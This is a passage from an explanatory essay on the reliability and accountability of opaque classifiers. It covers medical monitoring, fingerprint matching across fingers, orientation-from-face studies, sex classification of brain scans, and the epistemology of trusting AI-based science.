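A single hospital sees too few cases of a cancer this rare to notice a change in the classifier's miss rate. A hospital that scans 20,000 people a year should expect the classifier to miss only about two cancers, so the developer or a regulator has to combine data from many hospitals. The AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse performance data after a system goes on sale. The European Union had planned a binding template for monitoring plans, but the Digital Omnibus removed it, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.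 For classifiers that use patterns humans cannot see, the Commission should use that guidance to ask developers to follow up negative results and report error rates separately for each scanner and group of patients.

Independent tests can find some failures before they harm patients. An outside laboratory could test every new version of a classifier on its own private collection of scans from people whose later health is known. The laboratory would only need to run the software, not publish it, so developers' reluctance to release their models would be less of an obstacle. A court could then compare Clara's scanner with an independent figure instead of the developer's own, and a hospital could show that it had good reason to rely on the classifier.

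None of this would help Clara if the classifier was working as advertised and her doctors and the hospital did nothing wrong. A classifier that is not defective will still miss one in ten people with her cancer, and she would have no claim against its developer, the doctors or the hospital. New Zealand and the Nordic countries already compensate some medical injuries without proof of negligence. A similar fund, paid for by developers and hospitals, could cover the errors they knew would happen. Its administrators would have to decide whether a missed cancer counts as an injury if no doctor could have found it without the software.

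## Are the problems the same outside medicine?

Clara's illness revealed that the classifier had missed her cancer, and a biopsy could confirm it. Outside medicine, people may never find out that a classifier's result about them was wrong, or even that they were classified. Fields differ in whether they have an independent reference standard, whether errors become apparent over time, and whether the person classified can contest the result.

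| Use | Independent reference standard | Does time reveal errors? | Can the person contest the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing disease | Often a scan, a biopsy or later illness | Often, if someone follows up | Yes, usually by having another test |
| Linking fingerprints from crime scenes | Yes in research collections, seldom in a real case | Seldom | Yes, in court, with expert help |
| Inferring orientation from faces | Only what the person says or does | Only if the person reveals more | Hardly, and the person may not know about it |
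| Sorting brain scans by sex | Recorded sex, but nothing equivalent for what differs | Later studies may | Seldom needs to, since the claim is about groups |

### Fingerprints from different fingers

Fingerprint examiners can match a print from a left thumb only with another print from the same thumb. If a burglar leaves a thumbprint at one house and a print from his little finger at another, the prints alone will not connect the two burglaries. Guo, Ray and colleagues trained a network to judge whether prints from two different fingers came from the same person (*Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, 2024).

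The network turns each print into a list of 512 numbers, and two prints count as a match if their lists are close enough. In training, it receives three prints at a time: a reference print *a*, a print *p* from another of the same person's fingers, and a print *n* from someone else. The loss is

max{*d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + 0.2, 0},

where *d* is the distance between two lists. The loss reaches zero once the stranger's print is at least 0.2 farther from the reference than the print from the same person.

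Guo and colleagues first trained the network on 525,000 synthetic prints, then on 53,315 real ones from 927 people. They tested it on 133 other people from three US government collections, one of which had supplied no training prints. They took the two prints in each matching pair from different recording sessions, so that the network could not match them by a mark on the sensor. They also took all three prints in each training example from the same collection, so that it could not use differences in background to find the match.

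Half of the test pairs matched, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Columbia University's announcement of the study, *AI Discovers That Not Every Fingerprint Is Unique* (Evarts, 2024), gives an accuracy of 77% for a single pair. *Automating Detective Work*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a figure of 85% from Guo and doesn't explain the difference. The researchers claim over 99.99% confidence that the similarity exists. That number is too high, because their statistical tests treated each pair as a separate observation even though many pairs involved the same people. But the network did better than chance on all three collections and for every combination of fingers, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

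To find out what makes the prints similar, the researchers reduced them to simpler images and trained a network on each kind. The network trained only on the direction of the ridges did almost as well as one trained on full prints. The network trained only on minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, did barely better than guessing, although examiners rely on minutiae more than on anything else. These results are stronger evidence than the study's heatmaps, because other laboratories can measure ridge direction. They show that ridge direction carries enough information to do the task, but not that the original network used it. Hod Lipson, who supervised the work, said "We don't know for sure how the AI does it" to the BBC, as quoted by CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

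Forensic experts objected that the finding was not new. Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science at Lausanne, says in *Could AI improve forensics by finding similarities in fingerprints?* (Duboust, 2024) that people have known since the early days of fingerprinting that general patterns are more alike within a person than between people. Guo answers in KSL's *Are fingerprints unique?* that nobody had systematically measured the similarity or tried to match different fingers automatically. Both may be right. The ridge pattern is visible, so examiners may be able to see the similarity but have had little reason to practise using it. The study compared the network with chance, not with examiners, so it does not show how well examiners would do at the same task.

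The university's headline also confuses similar prints with identical ones. Two prints can have similar ridge directions but different minutiae. Simon Cole, a criminologist quoted by KSL, points out that finding similar prints does not refute the belief that no two are exactly alike. *How Often are Fingerprints Repeated in the Population?* (2024) makes the same mistake as the headline when it cites Guo's results as evidence that prints from two fingers can be identical.

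*Bi-Encoder Contrastive Learning for Fingerprint and Iris Biometrics* (So, Lis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with new networks and about 100,000 prints from 274 people in another collection. It found the similarity again, but with a lower AUC than the original study's best. The replication is only partly independent, since Lipson and another of the original researchers took part. The paper also doesn't mention requiring matching prints to come from different sessions, so the networks could have used a shortcut that Guo's team had prevented. The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, an AUC of 0.91 for matching a person's left and right irises, because two eyes photographed together share a camera and lighting.

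The replication also complicates the explanation, because when So and colleagues generated pictures of what the deeper layers of their fingerprint network respond to, the pictures showed patterns like minutiae, which Guo's team had found nearly useless. Such pictures are hard to interpret, so the earlier experiment with simplified prints is better evidence.

### What a court could do with such a match

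Suppose police have 1,000 suspects, one of whom left the print, and each suspect's print on file is from a different finger than the one that left it. If the network is right about 77% of both matching and non-matching pairs, it will probably flag the culprit, but also about 230 innocent people. Each flagged suspect has roughly a one in 300 chance of being the culprit. At 85% accuracy, the chance is still about one in 180.

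The match would matter more if other evidence already pointed to the suspect. If that evidence made it 50% likely that he left the print, a match would raise the probability to 77%. A court could give the match this modest weight, but jurors who heard "fingerprint match" might treat it like a conventional one. Guo and colleagues write that their system is not suitable as deciding evidence in court.

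The researchers propose using the network to generate leads, and estimate that with several prints from each scene it could narrow 1,000 suspects to about 40. Their method of counting leads assumes an unlimited supply of suspects, so there is always another true match to find. A real list may contain only one culprit, and if the network misses him, the police can investigate everyone on the shortlist without finding him. The researchers also suggest dropping suspects whose other fingerprints do not resemble the print from the scene. At 77% accuracy, that would eliminate the culprit almost a quarter of the time.

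Police can usually do better by comparing prints from the same finger. Cole notes that they routinely record all ten fingers, so they would rarely have a person's prints on file without the finger they need. Once they have a suspect, they can take any missing prints, much as a doctor can order an echocardiogram after a positive ECG. Using the network to decide whose prints to check first is therefore much easier to defend than using it to convict someone. But even using it to set priorities exposes innocent people to investigation, and Guo and colleagues warn that errors may fall more heavily on some demographic groups.

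The check also depends on print quality. The study mostly used clean, complete prints, whereas prints from crime scenes are often smudged or partial. Champod doubts that such small correlations would help much with such prints. Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM, describes cases in which face recognition wrongly matched a blurred surveillance image to a driving licence and an innocent man went to prison.

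Errors like that can stay hidden because a criminal case often has no independent reference standard. A research collection records whose finger made each print, but in a real case the nearest equivalent is a conviction. If the match helped produce the conviction, treating the conviction as confirmation of the match would make the network look more accurate than it is.

### Sexual and political orientation from photographs

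In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* that a classifier could tell gay from heterosexual people in photographs. They used 35,326 pictures from an American dating website and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they were looking for. Given one picture each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, the classifier picked the gay man 81% of the time, and it was right 71% of the time for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

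Like the ophthalmologists, the human judges had no training for the task. The comparison also used equal numbers of gay and heterosexual people. Suppose instead that 5% of men in a population are gay, and that the classifier is wrong equally often about gay and heterosexual men. An AUC of 0.81 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%, and only about one in eight of the men it labels gay would be gay.

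Wang and Kosinski thought the classifier used both fixed features, such as face shape, and grooming. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018) that choices about appearance and photography could account for much of its success. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that lesbian women wore eyeshadow less often than straight women. Given one woman from each group, someone who guessed which was lesbian from eyeshadow alone, and guessed at random when it didn't distinguish them, would be right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like hair length and glasses, raised this to 70%, nearly the classifier's score from one photograph. Such habits could therefore explain the result for women, but the survey doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

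John Leuner tested the claim in a 2019 replication study with 20,910 pictures from dating websites. His network was 68% accurate for men and 77% for women, so women were now easier to classify than men. When he blurred the pictures so heavily that little more than brightness and colour remained, a new network was still 63% accurate for men and 72% for women. Much of the signal therefore does not require the fine shape of the face, and could come from skin, make-up, lighting or where people photograph themselves.

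Kosinski made a similar claim about politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), using pictures of over a million people from Facebook and a dating website. The classifier identified which of two people was the conservative 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges. Its accuracy fell only to 69% when the two people had the same age, sex and ethnicity, so it was not simply detecting those traits. It could still have used facial expression and head angle, which were both related to people's politics.

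Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang controlled those habits in a later study, published in *American Psychologist* in 2024. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions, a fixed pose and standardised grooming. After they removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated at 0.22 with people's political views. If the predictions and the views both follow a bell curve, the algorithm would pick the more conservative of two random people about 57% of the time. Human raters did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.21. Some information about politics therefore seems to remain in a standardised face, but this experiment gives no reason to think that people can't detect it. The classifier's large advantage appeared in photographs that people had chosen themselves.

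### When a correct answer is the harm

A patient usually wants a correct diagnosis because it can lead to treatment. A gay man who has not told his family, or who lives in a country that imprisons gay people, may be safer if a classifier that predicts sexual orientation misclassifies him. Better training data, external validation and a lower error rate would then make the classifier more dangerous to him.

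This is partly because the results inform different people. A patient does not know her own ejection fraction, so the ECG network's result can give her information she needs. People generally know their own sexual orientation and how they vote, so a classifier that predicts these gives new information only to somebody else, who has a reason to use it mainly when asking is impossible or the answer might be a lie.

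People also have very little chance to contest such a result. If the police wrongly label a heterosexual man gay, no test comparable to a biopsy can prove them wrong. He would have to offer details of his private life, which the police could refuse to believe. The European ruling on automated decisions helps people who know that a company has scored them, but a stranger can run someone's photograph through a classifier without that person knowing.

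Requiring a classifier to have a good record before anyone relies on it therefore gives no protection here, and rules about permitted uses matter more. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer their sexual orientation or political opinions. The prohibition applies regardless of accuracy, which makes sense because both right and wrong answers can hurt people.

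### Sorting brain scans by sex

In brain research, the dispute is more about what a classifier's answers mean than whether they are right. In 2024, Srikanth Ryali, Yuan Zhang and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on functional MRI scans from about 1,500 adults aged 20 to 35. These scans estimate brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. The network distinguished men from women with over 90% accuracy in cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly set aside part of the data for testing. Vinod Menon, the senior researcher, told Stanford Medicine (2024) that overlooking sex differences in brain organisation could lead scientists to miss key factors in psychiatric disorders.

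Other groups had already classified people by sex from their brain activity. In *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018) did this with over 80% accuracy from electrical recordings of the scalp, a task they say seems impossible for people. In *Sex Classification by Resting State Brain Connectivity*, Weis, Patil and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on one group of people and tested it on two others.

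In *Not so binary or generalizable*, a letter responding to the Stanford study, Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025) point out that the network misclassified 18% of people outside its original sample, which was about average for such classifiers over the previous 12 years. They also criticise a plot in which men and women form two completely separate clusters, because the Stanford researchers plotted only the measures that differed most between the sexes within their sample. A network with millions of parameters can easily separate 1,500 people in this way, even if men and women overlap a great deal on every ordinary measure of the brain.

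Their most important objection concerns brain size. Men have larger brains on average, and size affects how areas of the brain connect, so a network that seems to detect a difference in organisation may partly be detecting size. If the average volumes of men's and women's brains were 1.2 standard deviations apart, and a scan revealed volume perfectly, volume alone would classify 73% of people correctly. A network that classified 82% correctly would have found something more, but most of its advantage over guessing could still come from size. Researchers could check by comparing men and women whose brains are equally large. *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks* (Leming and Suckling, 2021) introduced an algorithm for balancing several such confounding factors at once.

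Later work supports the existence of sex differences in the brain but not a single male or female pattern. Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026), in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, scanned 978 people as they performed seven tasks. They found reproducible differences in activity across 85% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The differences were small to moderate, mostly changed from task to task, and did not correspond to differences in brain volume. Classifiers could predict sex from activity, from volume or from behaviour, so a correct prediction alone does not show what distinguishes the sexes.

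The network's accuracy cannot show where the differences come from either. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, quotes the Stanford team's conclusion that its findings underscore the role of sex as a "biological determinant" of brain organisation. But a 30-year-old woman has also spent 30 years being treated as female, which may have affected her education, work, exercise and stress, and all of these could influence her brain. Recorded sex predicts both these experiences and her biology, so the network would be equally accurate whether it had detected the effects of one or the other.

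Lockhart and colleagues also reject the Stanford team's attempt to explain the network by identifying the brain areas that mattered most. They argue that a phenomenon either needs a network with millions of parameters or has a form that scientists can understand, but not both. That is too strong, because a network can combine a difference people can describe with many that they cannot. *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy*, a preprint by Luo, Hettwer and colleagues (2026), describes one difference. Across four datasets with 3,355 people aged 5 to 23, males had stronger connections between the brain's functional networks and females had stronger connections within them. Other researchers can measure this difference without the Stanford classifier and study how it changes with age or brain size, but it does not show what the classifier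 used.

### Can scientists trust a result that nobody can vouch for?

Scientists routinely depend on work they cannot check. A biologist in a large collaboration may accept a statistician's analysis without being able to follow it, and a brain researcher may use someone else's classifier without being able to check it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that such dependence requires trust and not just reliance. People can rely on a thermometer, but they can trust only someone who can be held accountable, such as the statistician. A classifier cannot be held accountable, and if nobody can follow its computation, nobody can take informed responsibility for how it works. Koskinen concludes that the usual account of trust in science fails when scientists use such systems.

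Suppose an epidemiologist uses a network to sort a million X-rays into healthy and diseased, then publishes the rate of disease in each city. A colleague asks why one borderline X-ray counted as diseased. If human readers had sorted the X-rays, one of them could state the criteria, and the colleague could object that they were too broad. With the network, the results may depend on a cutoff between healthy and diseased that nobody chose. In a 2024 response to the philosopher Uwe Peters, Koskinen argued that trust requires someone who can describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones.

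In his reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that it needs full transparency. Human minds are opaque too, and irrelevant features can influence an expert's judgement without the expert noticing. If opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to protein deposits in the brain, describe her training and cite her record. That seems to be enough for others to trust her diagnosis, even though nobody can inspect her thinking. Peters argues that developers can offer similar reasons for a classifier's output, including post hoc explanations that they have tested, for example by masking the features an explanation highlights.

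Peters also thinks Koskinen's view would let developers off too easily. Developers choose the training data, test the system and decide when to release it. If opacity meant they could not be responsible for its results as a matter of knowledge, they could avoid that responsibility by building something nobody understands. Koskinen replies that they would still be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible. Peters answers that this leaves out their responsibility to meet scientific standards, which they can meet without following every step of the computation.

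Peters's comparison, like the defence of heatmaps, works less well for hidden patterns, because colleagues can check protein deposits but not a highlighted patch of retina that looks normal to them. Besides a good record, Peters asks for explanations that are understandable, plausible and reasonably faithful to the model, which the most accurate retinal networks do not yet provide. He asks for more than some reliabilists do, although he presents his view as the less demanding side of this debate.

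*Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Laboratories can check its predictions by experiment, so a biologist can have good reason to use the network even if nobody can say how it reached a particular answer. The epidemiologist's borderline X-rays are different, because no experiment can settle how much damage should count as disease. Koskinen's worry is most serious for classifications like these, where the correct answer depends partly on a choice that scientists ought to be able to debate.

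### What carries over from medicine

Shortcuts, unfair comparisons with untrained people, and false alarms about rare traits arise in every field because they come from how classifiers learn and how people test them. In every field, it is also hard to say what an accurate network has found, even when the reference standard is as good as it was for the brain scans.

Medicine's main advantage is that doctors often learn the correct answer eventually, whereas the police may never learn who committed a burglary. Any field that can check its answers independently has the same advantage. Protein research, for example, has good reference standards.

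The argument for acting on an unexplained medical result also depends on the doctor's duties to act in the patient's interest, ask for consent and keep the result confidential. A detective has no duty to act in a suspect's interest, though courts and defence lawyers offer the suspect some protection. Someone who runs a stranger's photograph through a sexual orientation classifier may have no professional duties. If a classifier has a reliable record, all three could be justified in believing its result, but the doctor's permission to act on it does not extend to the other two.
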